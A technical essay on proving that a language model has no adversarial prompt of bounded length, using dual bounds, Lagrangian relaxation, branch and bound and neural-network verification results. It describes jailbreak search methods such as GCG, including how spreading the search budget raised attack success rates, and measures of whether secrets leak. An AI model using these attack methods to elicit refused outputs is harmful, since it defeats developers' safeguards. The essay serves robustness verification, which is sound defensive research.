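# Proving that no adversarial prompt exists: dual bounds, relaxations and the gap to known attacks

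## The claim to be proved, and what a dual bound is

An adversarial prompt is text that makes a language model do something its developers trained it to refuse. People write such prompts by hand or use a program to search for them. Finding one proves that the model has one, since anyone can run the prompt to confirm that it works, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists, because the program may have missed it.

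Discrete optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best among finitely many options, also has tools that compute an upper bound on the value of any option. If someone computed such a bound on how badly a model can respond, and it was low enough, they would have proved that no adversarial prompt of the stated length exists. Researchers disagree about whether this is feasible for language models of the size people use.

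### From prompt to logits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short chunks such as a common word, part of a rare word or a punctuation mark. The model's vocabulary is its fixed list of tokens. Each token has a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers set during training. From the vectors of the tokens in the text, the model computes one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. To write an answer, the model uses the logits to choose a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

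A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, turns token vectors into logits through a series of layers. Each layer makes two additions to the vector at each position. The first comes from attention heads. Each head multiplies a "query" computed at the current position with a "key" computed at each position up to that one, uses the softmax function to turn the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of a further set of vectors, the "values". The second comes from a small feed-forward network that treats every position separately. The layer rescales the vectors to a standard size before each step. OpenAI's GPT-2 small, an old model that verification researchers still use as a test case, has 12 such layers with 12 heads each and vectors of 768 numbers (Ataei, 2026, *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*). All of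 this is explicit arithmetic, so a model with fixed weights is a mathematical function, and we can ask what its maximum is.

Developers train chat models to decline certain requests, and a reply that declines is called a refusal. An adversarial string is a sequence of tokens that makes the model comply with such a request when placed before it (a prefix) or after it (a suffix).

### The claim as a maximum

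Fix a model, one harmful request, a rule for choosing each next token, and a length $k$. The prompt domain $D_k$ is the set of all prefixes of at most $k$ tokens. For each prefix $p$, run the model on $p$ followed by the request and compute from its output a number $s(p)$, the attack score. A common choice is the log-probability that the answer opens with some agreed affirmative phrase. The attack succeeds when the score reaches a fixed threshold $\theta$. The claim that the domain holds no adversarial string is then

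$$\max_{p \in D_k} s(p) < \theta.$$

Other papers state the same claim in different notation. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness as one minus the largest expected damage over all admissible attacks. *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) considers leaked secrets. A judge program marks each output as a leak or not, and the model passes only if the probability of a leak stays within a bound for every prompt up to a given length.

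A proof covers only what the score measures. If the score measures how likely the answer is to begin with "Sure", a proof does not rule out an attack that gets the harmful answer with a different opening, as *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) points out.

The domain is finite, so one could in principle try everything. Take a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which is the size Meta's Llama 3 models use, and suppose a machine that scores 10,000 prefixes a second:

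| Prefix length | Number of strings | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1.3 × 10⁵ | 13 seconds |
| 2 | about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 19 days |
| 3 | about 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 6,700 years |
| 20 | about 10¹⁰² | about 5 × 10⁹⁰ years |

At length one, checking every string is itself a proof. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for a neighbouring problem in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They took ten reward models (models trained to score answers by human preference) with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and used them to score every token in the vocabulary as a one-word answer to a question. For longer answers, they used search instead. Exhaustive checking is still possible at length two, given enough money and time. From length three on, we have to reason about many strings at once.

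A claim about every prompt has to specify the arithmetic as well as the weights, even when it is checked by running every prompt. Feng and Stiller recorded the answers to all 4,096 prompts in the domain for each of 48 pairings of a planted secret with a fine-tuned model. For one of the 48, running the prompts in batches gave a different verdict from running them one at a time, presumably because the rounding differs.

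### What search can show

No prefix can score higher than the true maximum, so the best score found so far, called the attack bound, is a lower bound on that maximum.

Most automated attacks on models with accessible weights use gradient-guided token search, and Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the standard version. GCG keeps one current string and, for each position in it, uses the gradient of the loss (the attack score with its sign reversed) to estimate how much every possible replacement token would help. These estimates are linear approximations, which can be inaccurate for a change as large as swapping a token, so GCG uses them only to make a shortlist. It samples a batch of single-token changes from the shortlist, runs the model on each, keeps the best and repeats. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) used suffixes of 20 tokens, batches of 128 and 500 steps,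 or at most 64,000 strings. They also found that the string with the best current score often does not lead to the best final one. When they used the same 500 steps to do ten short runs and then continue the four most promising results, GCG's success rate on its source model rose from 43.7% to 78.7%.

So a failed attack might have succeeded if it had spent its budget better. It is hard to measure how much a limited search can miss, because usually nobody knows the right answer, but Feng and Stiller's complete records make this possible. In 30 of their pairings, at least one of the 4,096 prompts leaked the secret. An auditor who tried 256 of the prompts at random, one in sixteen, would be expected to miss every leak in 41% of those pairings. GCG is more effective than random sampling, but it covers a far smaller share of its domain. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Red-Teaming*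 that such testing establishes "only the absence of attacks tried".

### Bounds from above

A dual bound is a computed number $U$ with $s(p) \le U$ for every $p$ in the domain. Together with the attack bound $A$ it encloses the truth:

$$A \le \max_{p \in D_k} s(p) \le U.$$

If $A$ reaches the threshold, an adversarial string exists and the attacker can exhibit it. If $U$ lies below the threshold, none exists, and $U$ together with the computation behind it is a certificate. When the threshold falls between the two, nobody knows. The distance $U - A$ is the certification gap. Some authors already report both numbers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a verified upper bound beside the strongest attack's lower bound, one layer at a time, for models such as GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. (Much of the verification literature minimises a safety margin instead of maximising an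 attack score, so there attacks give the upper bound and certificates the lower one.)

A bound of this kind has to cover strings that nobody runs. The usual way to get one is a relaxation, which replaces the problem with an easier one that allows all the original options and perhaps some others. The maximum over this larger set is at least as large as the original maximum, so it is a valid upper bound. The extra options may make it too high to be useful.

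Lagrangian relaxation is the classic case, and the proof that it works takes three lines. Suppose the task is to maximise $f(x)$ over a finite set $X$, subject to a budget: the cost $c(x)$ may not exceed $b$. Drop the budget, and instead charge a price $\lambda \ge 0$, the multiplier, for each unit of overspending, with a refund at the same rate for each unit left over. The new problem is

$$L(\lambda) = \max_{x \in X} \big[ f(x) + \lambda\,(b - c(x)) \big].$$

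Now take any $x$ that respects the budget. Since $b - c(x)$ is not negative,

$$f(x) \le f(x) + \lambda\,(b - c(x)) \le L(\lambda).$$

This holds for every permitted $x$, including the best one, so the true maximum is at most $L(\lambda)$. This result, called weak duality, doesn't require $f$ to be convex or smooth, so it applies when $f$ is a neural network. It also holds for every allowed multiplier, so a bad choice of $\lambda$ loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it. Ataei relies on the corresponding fact for a wider class of problems, where any feasible point of the dual problem certifies an upper bound, even if the solver hasn't found the best one.

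The Lagrangian dual is the smallest value of $L(\lambda)$ over all multipliers $\lambda$. Finding it is the easy part, because $L$ is a maximum of straight lines and therefore convex, so any local minimum is also global. The unused budget at the current solution shows which way to move $\lambda$. *Provably Data-driven Lagrangian Relaxation for Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2026) proves the corresponding two facts for minimisation problems, where $L$ is concave and is maximised over $\lambda$.

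The method helps when the dropped constraint was the only link between the positions of a string. The best token for each position can then be found separately, and for 20 positions the work falls from scoring 10¹⁰² strings to computing about 2.6 million token scores. In a transformer, the positions interact in every layer, so dropping a single budget constraint does not separate them. Verification tools instead assign Lagrange multipliers to the constraints that describe the layers, as *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) does for simpler networks.

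### A worked example with two positions

Take two positions with three tokens each and a total cost budget of 2. The attack score is the sum of the two token scores, and the threshold is 4.5.

| | Token at cost 0 | Token at cost 1 | Token at cost 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Position 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Six of the nine pairs fit the budget. The highest score among them is 4, which three pairs reach (4 + 0, 3 + 1 and 0 + 4). Since 4 is below 4.5, no adversarial string exists. The remaining question is whether the Lagrangian bound can prove this.

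With the multiplier $\lambda$ set to 2, the penalized scores in position 1 are 0, 3 − 2 = 1 and 4 − 4 = 0, with a maximum of 1. In position 2 they are 0, 1 − 2 = −1 and 4 − 4 = 0, with a maximum of 0. Adding $\lambda$ times the budget, 2 × 2 = 4, gives a bound of 5. No other $\lambda$ gives a tighter bound: between 1 and 2 the bound is $7 - \lambda$, between 2 and 3 it is $3 + \lambda$, and outside that range it is higher still. The best Lagrangian bound is therefore 5, which is above the threshold, so it does not prove the claim even though the claim is true.

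The extra point arises because the relaxation allows mixtures of tokens, which no real prompt can contain. If position 1 takes its middle token, and position 2 takes half of its highest-cost token and half of its zero-cost one, the cost is 1 + 1 = 2, within the budget, and the score is 3 + 2 = 5.

The remedy is to split the domain into two cases, one where position 2 takes its third token and one where it does not, and to bound each case separately.

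| Multiplier | Whole domain | Position 2 takes its third token | Position 2 does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

If position 2 takes its third token, it uses the whole budget. With a multiplier of 3, the maximum then uses no budget at position 1, and the bound is 4. If position 2 does not take that token, a multiplier of 1 also gives a bound of 4. Both bounds are below 4.5 and the two cases cover all possibilities, so the claim is proved. In each row, the bound for the whole domain equals the larger of the two bounds beside it, so the split would gain nothing if both halves had to use the same multiplier. It helps because each half can have its own.

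### Branch and bound, soundness and completeness

Repeating that step gives branch and bound. The program splits the domain, bounds each part from above, discards the parts whose bound is below the threshold and splits the rest again. When no part remains, the discarded parts and their bounds form the certificate. If the program tests an actual string that reaches the threshold, the claim is false and the search ends.

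A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it eventually proves or disproves every claim. Branch and bound is sound as long as every bound it uses is sound. On a finite prompt domain it is also complete, because in the worst case it splits the domain until each part holds a single string, then runs the model on that string. This worst case is exhaustive checking, so completeness alone doesn't make the method practical for 20-token prompts. A method that computes one relaxation and stops is incomplete, because it can return "don't know" instead of a proof.

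Practitioners treat soundness as non-negotiable. The yearly neural-network verification competition gives ten points for a correct proof, ten for a valid counterexample and nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", but deducts 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Wrong answers do occur. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that GPT-2's most likely next token stays the same under small changes to a given input, but under one setting of the method, an attack changed the token in two of the certified cases.

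*BEAVER* (2025) applies branch and bound to a language model's answers rather than its prompts. For one fixed prompt, it bounds the probability that the model's answer has a given property. It starts with the range 0 to 1, repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished answer by one token, and has valid lower and upper bounds after every step. To prove the claim about prefixes, branch and bound would have to search over inputs instead, and there the model's probabilities don't show which branches matter.

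### Four views of whether it can be done

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a dual-bound certificate over all short prefixes of a production-scale language model. In the nearest precedent, *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (2025), Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron fix a long string and a final token, and ask whether inserting any string of up to a set length between the two can change the model's next token. Their algorithm computes an upper bound on how far the inserted string can move any logit. If that bound is less than half the gap between the top two logits, no insertion can change the output. The theorem covers every insertion, but only for a one-layer transformer, and the experiments consider only insertions that reorder a single passage. They write that the bounds are too loose to be useful for deeper models.

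Researchers who build general verifiers would continue from there with better relaxations and more branching. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by Xiangru Zhong and Huan Zhang, won VNN-COMP 2026. It combines branch and bound with bound propagation, which computes guaranteed ranges for each layer's values from those of another layer. Ladner and colleagues list an image network with 138 million parameters among the benchmarks, but the vision transformers on the list have only two or three layers.

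Other researchers expect little from methods that treat the network as a generic formula. They want proofs that use what the particular model has learned or how it is built. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved a lower bound on how often one trained transformer picks out the largest token of a sequence. Feng and Stiller show that certification becomes tractable for models in which short local windows feed a single global attention head.

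Other work proves something about an altered system and leaves the original model uncertified. Chen and colleagues certify a GPT-4o harm detector against suffixes averaging 6.41 tokens. They use randomized smoothing, which runs a model on many randomly altered copies of the input and averages the results. The erase-and-check defence deletes parts of the prompt and passes what remains to a filter. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) describes its certificate as a guarantee of detecting any harmful prompt that carries a short adversarial suffix. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) restricts the model itself in order to bound its chance of answering outside its intended subject.

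Sceptics argue that the universal claim cannot be proved. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) argues that there are infinitely many adversarial prompts, since one can always lengthen a known one with harmless text. That argument requires prompts of unlimited length. Similarly, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) acknowledges that its impossibility theorem no longer holds once a model's outputs have a maximum length. For a claim about prompts of at most $k$ tokens, the objection has to be about the amount of computation a proof requires. Feng and Stiller show that certifying a bounded domain is co-NP-complete for general models, so no method is likely to be fast on every instance.

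## The case for general relaxations and branch and bound

General verifiers treat a neural network as a list of equations and need no theory of what it has learned. A transformer is also a list of equations, and auto_LiRPA, the software library underneath α,β-CROWN, already accepts transformers. The researchers who build these verifiers can argue that language models can't yet be verified only because the bounds are too loose and verification takes too much computation, and that both have been improving for a decade.

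The clearest evidence comes from ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that compute how an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. When researchers first checked ten safety properties on them, the runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner and colleagues included 186 such checks in the 2026 competition, with a limit of 116 seconds each, and three tools completed all of them.

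### Exact methods

Most verified networks use the ReLU, $y = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. It consists of two straight pieces. If we knew which piece applied at each neuron, the whole network would be a linear function, and maximising it would be easy. But $n$ neurons have up to $2^n$ combinations of pieces.

Exact methods search these combinations without listing them all. A satisfiability solver fixes the pieces one neuron at a time, checks whether the resulting linear equations can still hold together, and backtracks when they cannot. NeuralSAT, a tool from George Mason University, also records each impossible combination, so that it never explores the same dead end twice. Mixed-integer programming gives each neuron a switch $a$ instead. If $z$ can range from $\underline z < 0$ to $\bar z > 0$, the constraints

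$$y \ge 0,\quad y \ge z,\quad y \le \bar z\,a,\quad y \le z - \underline z\,(1-a),\quad a \in \{0,1\}$$

describe the ReLU exactly. Setting $a = 1$ forces $y = z$, and $a = 0$ forces $y = 0$. A neuron whose range lies entirely on one side of zero needs no switch. A standard solver can then run branch and bound on the switches.

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The competition tests such hard cases with 100 networks built from random logic puzzles of the type used in the hardness proof. α,β-CROWN solved all of them, but the puzzles have at most 100 variables.

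How long an exact method takes depends heavily on how the network was trained. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave a mixed-integer solver an hour per problem on image classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The solver finished on networks trained to be easy to verify, but often ran out of time on normally trained networks of the same size.

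### The Lagrangian dual of a network

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, gave up exactness to gain speed. They write each layer $l$ of a network as two equations,

$$z^l = W^l x^l + b^l, \qquad x^{l+1} = h^l(z^l), \qquad l = 0, \dots, L-1,$$

where $x^0$ is the input, $W^l$ and $b^l$ are the layer's weights, and $h^l$ is a function such as the ReLU that acts on each neuron separately. The quantity to maximise is a linear function of the last layer, $c^\top x^L + d$. In an image classifier, this could be the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right one.

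These equations are the only link between one layer and the next. Dvijotham and colleagues drop all of them and charge for violations, with a vector of multipliers $\mu^l$ for the first equation of each layer and $\lambda^l$ for the second:

$$\begin{aligned} g(\lambda,\mu) = \max_{x,\,z}\;\; & c^\top h^{L-1}(z^{L-1}) + d + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (\mu^l)^\top \big(z^l - W^l x^l - b^l\big) \\ & + \sum_{l=0}^{L-2} (\lambda^l)^\top \big(x^{l+1} - h^l(z^l)\big). \end{aligned}$$

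Each neuron stays within a range found beforehand by a method that needs less computation. The multipliers can be positive or negative, since an equation can fail in either direction. In a real run of the network, every equation holds and the penalties are zero, so by weak duality $g(\lambda,\mu)$ is a dual bound for any choice of multipliers.

Without the equations, the maximisation splits into small independent problems. Each hidden value $x^l_i$ appears only in linear terms, so its optimal value is at one end of its range, and the sign of its coefficient determines which end. Each $z^l_k$ has its own one-variable problem, which has a closed-form solution for common activation functions. The input problem is to maximise a linear function over the input set.

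That set doesn't have to be continuous. For a prefix of 20 tokens, the last step would mean finding, at each position, the vocabulary vector with the largest dot product with a fixed vector, which is easy even for a large vocabulary. (It gains nothing over a continuous relaxation, though, because a linear function has the same maximum over a set of vectors as over all mixtures of them.)

The multipliers still have to be chosen well. As with a single budget, the bound is convex in the multipliers, so a subgradient method can approach the best bound. The program can stop with a valid bound whenever it runs out of time, or as soon as the bound drops below the threshold.

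A network with two neurons is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ range over $[-1, 1]$, and let

$$z_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad z_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad \text{score} = \max(0, z_1) + \max(0, z_2).$$

Suppose the danger threshold is 1.25. The network is safe because its true maximum score is 1. If both $z_1$ and $z_2$ are positive, the score is $x_1$, and if only one is positive, the score equals that one, which is at most 1.

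We drop the two equations that define $z_1$ and $z_2$ and instead add the difference between the two sides of each to the objective, multiplied by the same $\mu$. Each neuron then contributes at most the maximum of $\max(0,z) + \mu z$ over $z \in [-1,1]$, and the inputs contribute at most the maximum of $-\mu x_1$ over the allowed inputs.

| Multiplier $\mu$ | From the two neurons | From the inputs | Dual bound |
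|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The best bound is 1.5, and no other choice of multipliers improves on it, so this method cannot certify the network.

### The triangle relaxation and its loss

For ReLU networks, Dvijotham and colleagues prove that the best multipliers give exactly the value of a linear program that Rüdiger Ehlers published in 2017. That program replaces each ReLU by a triangle. On the range $[-1, 1]$, the triangle is

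$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \tfrac{1}{2}(z + 1).$$

The first two constraints bound the output from below by the ReLU, and the third bounds it from above by the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1). At $z = -1$ and $z = 1$, the triangle allows only the correct output. At $z = 0$, the correct output is 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to 0.5.

In the two-neuron network, the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ gives $z_1 = z_2 = 0.5$. The true outputs are 0.5 each, but the triangles allow up to 0.75 each, which adds up to the bound of 1.5.

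The triangle is the smallest convex set that covers this neuron, so no convex relaxation of the neuron alone can be tighter. Any convex set that contains the two ends of the ReLU, (-1, 0) and (1, 1), also contains their midpoint, (0, 0.5). Every such relaxation therefore allows an output of 0.5 at input zero, where the true output is 0. This error compounds with depth, because loose ranges in one layer produce wider triangles in the next.

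### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues proved that, for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and other functions that act on each neuron separately, the best bound from the dual of Dvijotham and colleagues equals the bound from the tightest convex relaxation of each layer. The dual keeps the real ReLU curve inside its small problems instead of replacing it with a triangle, but this doesn't tighten the bound. Once the layers are separate, each small problem maximises a linear function over a single neuron's curve, and this maximum is the same over the curve as over its convex hull. Faster methods such as CROWN, which carries one straight line above and one below each neuron back through the network, amount to particular choices of multipliers for the same problem, so they can't give a tighter bound than the best layer-by-layer relaxation either.

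Salman and colleagues computed the optimal relaxation exactly to find out how much improvement was possible before reaching this limit. They solved linear programs to bound the range of every neuron, and the experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives results for the network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The attacker can change each pixel by up to the stated amount, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second column shows the share of images on which an attack succeeded, and the columns after it show the share that each method failed to certify.

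| Training and allowed change | Broken by attack | Not certified: exact solver, one hour | Not certified: optimal relaxation | Not certified: fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 0.02 | 10.06% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Normal, 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Against attacks, 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For verification, 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

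In the second row, which is for a network with 200 hidden neurons, the optimal relaxation narrows the gap to the attack from about 55 percentage points to 45. The exact solver certified another 17% of the images within its one-hour limit, so the relaxation failed to certify at least that many safe images.

They also searched, on ten images, for the largest change each method could certify. On MNIST, for networks trained normally or against attacks, the attack needed a change 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the factor was between 1.5 and 2.

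One solution, shown in the last row of the table, is to train the network so that its relaxation is nearly exact, but this usually lowers accuracy. The network in that row misclassified 4.09% of unaltered digits, compared with 2.05% for the normally trained one. When its developers trained it for changes of 0.3, it misclassified 39%. This approach can't be used when a language model has to be verified without retraining.

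### Constraints that link neurons

The barrier applies to relaxations that treat each neuron separately. In the two-neuron network, they allow $z_1$ and $z_2$ to take any pair of values in a square. The pairs the network can actually produce fill only the diamond $|z_1| + |z_2| \le 1$, because both neurons receive the same two inputs. The score is at most $|z_1| + |z_2|$, so a relaxation that includes the diamond constraint gives a bound of 1, which is exact. Salman and colleagues list this loss of correlations first among the sources of looseness in their framework.

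Useful constraints are hard to find when a network has thousands of neurons. α,β-CROWN uses cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that every real run of the network satisfies but some of the relaxation's spurious solutions violate. Its BICCOS component derives them from branch and bound. When the search proves that some combination of neuron states can't violate the property being verified, BICCOS turns that result into an inequality and applies it to the other branches.

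Semidefinite relaxation captures correlations more systematically. It uses the fact that $y = \max(0,z)$ is equivalent to $y \ge 0$, $y \ge z$ and $y^2 = yz$. The relaxation introduces a new variable for every product of two quantities, arranges these variables in a matrix, and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of actual products is. Maximising over such matrices is a convex problem.

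For the two-neuron network, we can follow the argument by hand. The equation $y_i^2 = y_i z_i$ rearranges to $(y_i - z_i/2)^2 = z_i^2/4$. Adding the two neurons gives

$$\big(y_1 - \tfrac{z_1}{2}\big)^2 + \big(y_2 - \tfrac{z_2}{2}\big)^2 = \frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2}{4} = \frac{x_1^2 + x_2^2}{8} \le \frac14 .$$

Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 1/4 have a sum of at most $\sqrt{2}/2$. Therefore

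$$y_1 + y_2 \;\le\; \frac{z_1 + z_2}{2} + \frac{\sqrt2}{2} \;=\; \frac{x_1}{2} + \frac{\sqrt2}{2} \;\le\; 1.21 .$$

Every step of this argument also holds in the semidefinite relaxation, so its bound is at most 1.21. That is below the threshold of 1.25, so the network is certified.

The drawback is the size of the matrix, which has a row and a column for every neuron. With 10,000 neurons it has 100 million entries, and a solver has to keep the whole matrix positive semidefinite at every step. Salman and colleagues add that it isn't clear how to extend the method to general activation functions.

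### Branching on neurons

The main way past the barrier, and the one competition winners use, is to split on the sign of a neuron's input. The ReLU is linear in each half, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation.

In the two-neuron network, we first split on the sign of $z_1$. If $z_1 \le 0$, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so this half is safe. If $z_1 \ge 0$, the first neuron outputs exactly $z_1$, but the triangle on the second neuron still allows a score of 1.5 at the input $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The whole excess arises because $z_2 = 0$ at this input, where the triangle is 0.5 too high. Splitting this half on the sign of $z_2$ removes the second triangle and gives a bound of 1 on both new parts, so the certificate needs only three parts.

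α,β-CROWN owes its name to the two sets of parameters it tunes while doing this. When a neuron's range includes zero, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on the ReLU, and the α parameters are these slopes. The β parameters are Lagrange multipliers for split conditions such as $z_1 \ge 0$, which the program folds into its bound propagation. This spares it from solving a separate linear program for every part of the domain. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain, the bounds for thousands of parts then become one batch of matrix multiplications, which is the kind of work that graphics processors do best.

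Lagrangian decomposition is similarly fast but uses a different dual. The older dual puts Lagrange multipliers on the network's equations. In Lagrangian decomposition, the solver gives neighbouring layers separate copies of the values they share and puts the multipliers on the differences between the copies, so each subproblem contains a whole layer with its equations intact. For ReLU networks, the best bound is again that of the triangle program, but the bounds reached before convergence are at least as tight as those from the older dual, and any of them can be used to discard part of the domain.

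The 2026 competition gives a rough measure of how much branch and bound adds. One entry, SuperSimple, was deliberately minimal and ran only an attack followed by CROWN with tuned slopes. It proved 544 properties in the main track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Not all of the difference is due to branching, since SuperSimple also ran without a GPU.

The tools also keep improving. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a new α,β-CROWN component that discards parts of a domain early and cut running time by more than half on one family of control problems. In 2026, second place went to Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. It scored 2,278.6 points to the winner's 2,344.0, with no penalties. If AI can write a near-winning verifier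 in two months, past rates of progress may be a poor guide to the next few years.

Memory is a harder limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN on a network whose one hidden layer had 262,144 neurons and over a billion weights. Splitting the work across two graphics processors cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes on each. But it also forced the program to use a cruder method for some intermediate ranges, which shifted the bounds by up to 792 on a deeper network of ordinary width. A second scheme, which splits only the storage of the weights, left the bounds identical and saved 34–39% of peak memory on wide networks. During branching, the tuned slopes took up more memory than the weights, and neither scheme was designed to handle the slopes.

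The number of splits is the bigger worry. GPT-2 small has 3,072 feed-forward neurons in each of its 12 layers at every position. That makes 737,280 neurons over 20 positions, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network. Branching is manageable only if the first bound is close enough that only a small fraction of the neurons need splitting. GPT-2 also uses a smooth activation function instead of ReLU. α,β-CROWN can split the range of a smooth function, but each piece is still curved, so a split reduces the error without removing it.

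### One perturbation for several inputs

Attackers value prefixes that work on many requests. To rule these out, a verifier doesn't have to show that every single request is safe.

Let $s_i(\delta)$ be the attack score on input $i$ when the attacker applies the change $\delta$, and let the threshold be 0. A universal change has to bring every score up to 0, so the quantity to bound is the largest possible value of the smallest score. The smallest of several numbers is never greater than a weighted average of them. For any weights $w_i \ge 0$ that sum to one,

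$$\max_\delta \min_i s_i(\delta) \;\le\; \max_\delta \sum_i w_i\, s_i(\delta).$$

The weights are Lagrange multipliers.

Suppose bound propagation has shown that $s_1(\delta) \le \delta - 0.5$ and $s_2(\delta) \le -\delta - 0.5$ for $\delta$ between −1 and 1. Taken separately, each score might reach 0.5, so neither input can be certified. With equal weights, the $\delta$ terms cancel and the average score is at most −0.5 for every $\delta$, so no single $\delta$ works on both inputs. A method that bounds the inputs one at a time cannot use the fact that any change in $\delta$ that raises one bound lowers the other.

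The inequality also holds when $\delta$ is a prefix and the inputs are different harmful requests. A verifier can bound how many of $n$ requests one prefix can unlock by attaching a yes-or-no variable to each request and passing the linear bounds to an integer solver. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* adds branching to bounds over several runs of a network. Ladner and colleagues note that the competition's new specification format, unlike the old one, lets users state claims about more than one network or run at once.

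Such a certificate would not rule out the possibility that every request has its own adversarial prefix. It also needs a useful bound on each score. If the bounds are so loose that every request appears breakable by every prefix, no weighting can produce a certificate.

### How large the verified networks are

The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGG-16, the image network mentioned earlier, which has slightly more parameters than GPT-2 small. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, and three other tools proved at least 15. But the benchmark dates from 2022, so the largest network has not grown since then, even though the tools have improved. Parameter count is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify.

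The table lists VGG-16, other benchmarks from the competition and, for comparison, the claim about prefixes. Its last row uses Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta that represents each token with 4,096 numbers.

| Network | Parameters | Input numbers | What may vary | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | from one pixel to all pixels of a given image, within limits | 18 of 18 |
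| Two-level lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 | anything in a fixed square | 32 of 32 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of aircraft positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | each pixel by 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | a box around paraphrases of one sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Llama 3 8B, 20-token prefix | 8 billion | 81,920 | any token at any position | not attempted |

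Verifiers can cover a wide input set if it has only a few dimensions, as with the lattice networks and ACAS Xu, or a high-dimensional one if each input can change only slightly. A prefix has fewer input numbers than a VGG-16 image, but each position can hold any token in the vocabulary, so the input set is both wide and high-dimensional. None of these benchmarks combines the two on a similar scale.

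Architecture matters more than size. The vision transformers have about one two-thousandth as many parameters as VGG-16, yet the winning tool left 77 of their 200 properties open. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed the benchmark, had already simplified the models by cutting layers and attention heads and using an easier kind of normalisation. It had also removed the images that basic bound propagation could verify, so the 62% success rate understates what the tools can do on typical images. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 properties, but the benchmark can't be used to confirm them. The team had excluded every image on which its attack succeeded, so an unsound verifier could go unnoticed. ACT received penalties for ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

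The sentence classifiers look closest to the problem of harmful prompts because one of them screens medical questions, but the proof covers only a two-layer network that receives 30 numbers. It doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, the separate language model that first turns the sentence into a vector. In 662 of the 1,080 boxes, α,β-CROWN found a point that the classifier gets wrong, but such a point need not correspond to any sentence.

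Researchers have tried general methods on real language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* carries its bounds through all 12 layers of GPT-2 small. With a safety factor of 2, it certifies the next token on 40% of 50 test inputs for changes of up to 0.002 in the input vectors. With a factor of 1.5, the rate was 54%, but some of those certificates were false. The larger factor removed every false certificate that the tests could detect, but the tests don't prove that the remaining certificates are correct.

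*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* uses sound bounds but analyzes one layer at a time, because the verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". This assessment comes from inside the field, since Tobias Ladner, one of the paper's two authors, also led the report on the 2026 competition. To study a later layer of GPT-2, the two researchers could not carry the set of possible inputs forward from the start, so they built a new set at that layer from the values that particular altered sentences produced there. The proofs hold for everything in the new set, but an allowed prompt may produce values outside it.

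## How bounds are carried through attention

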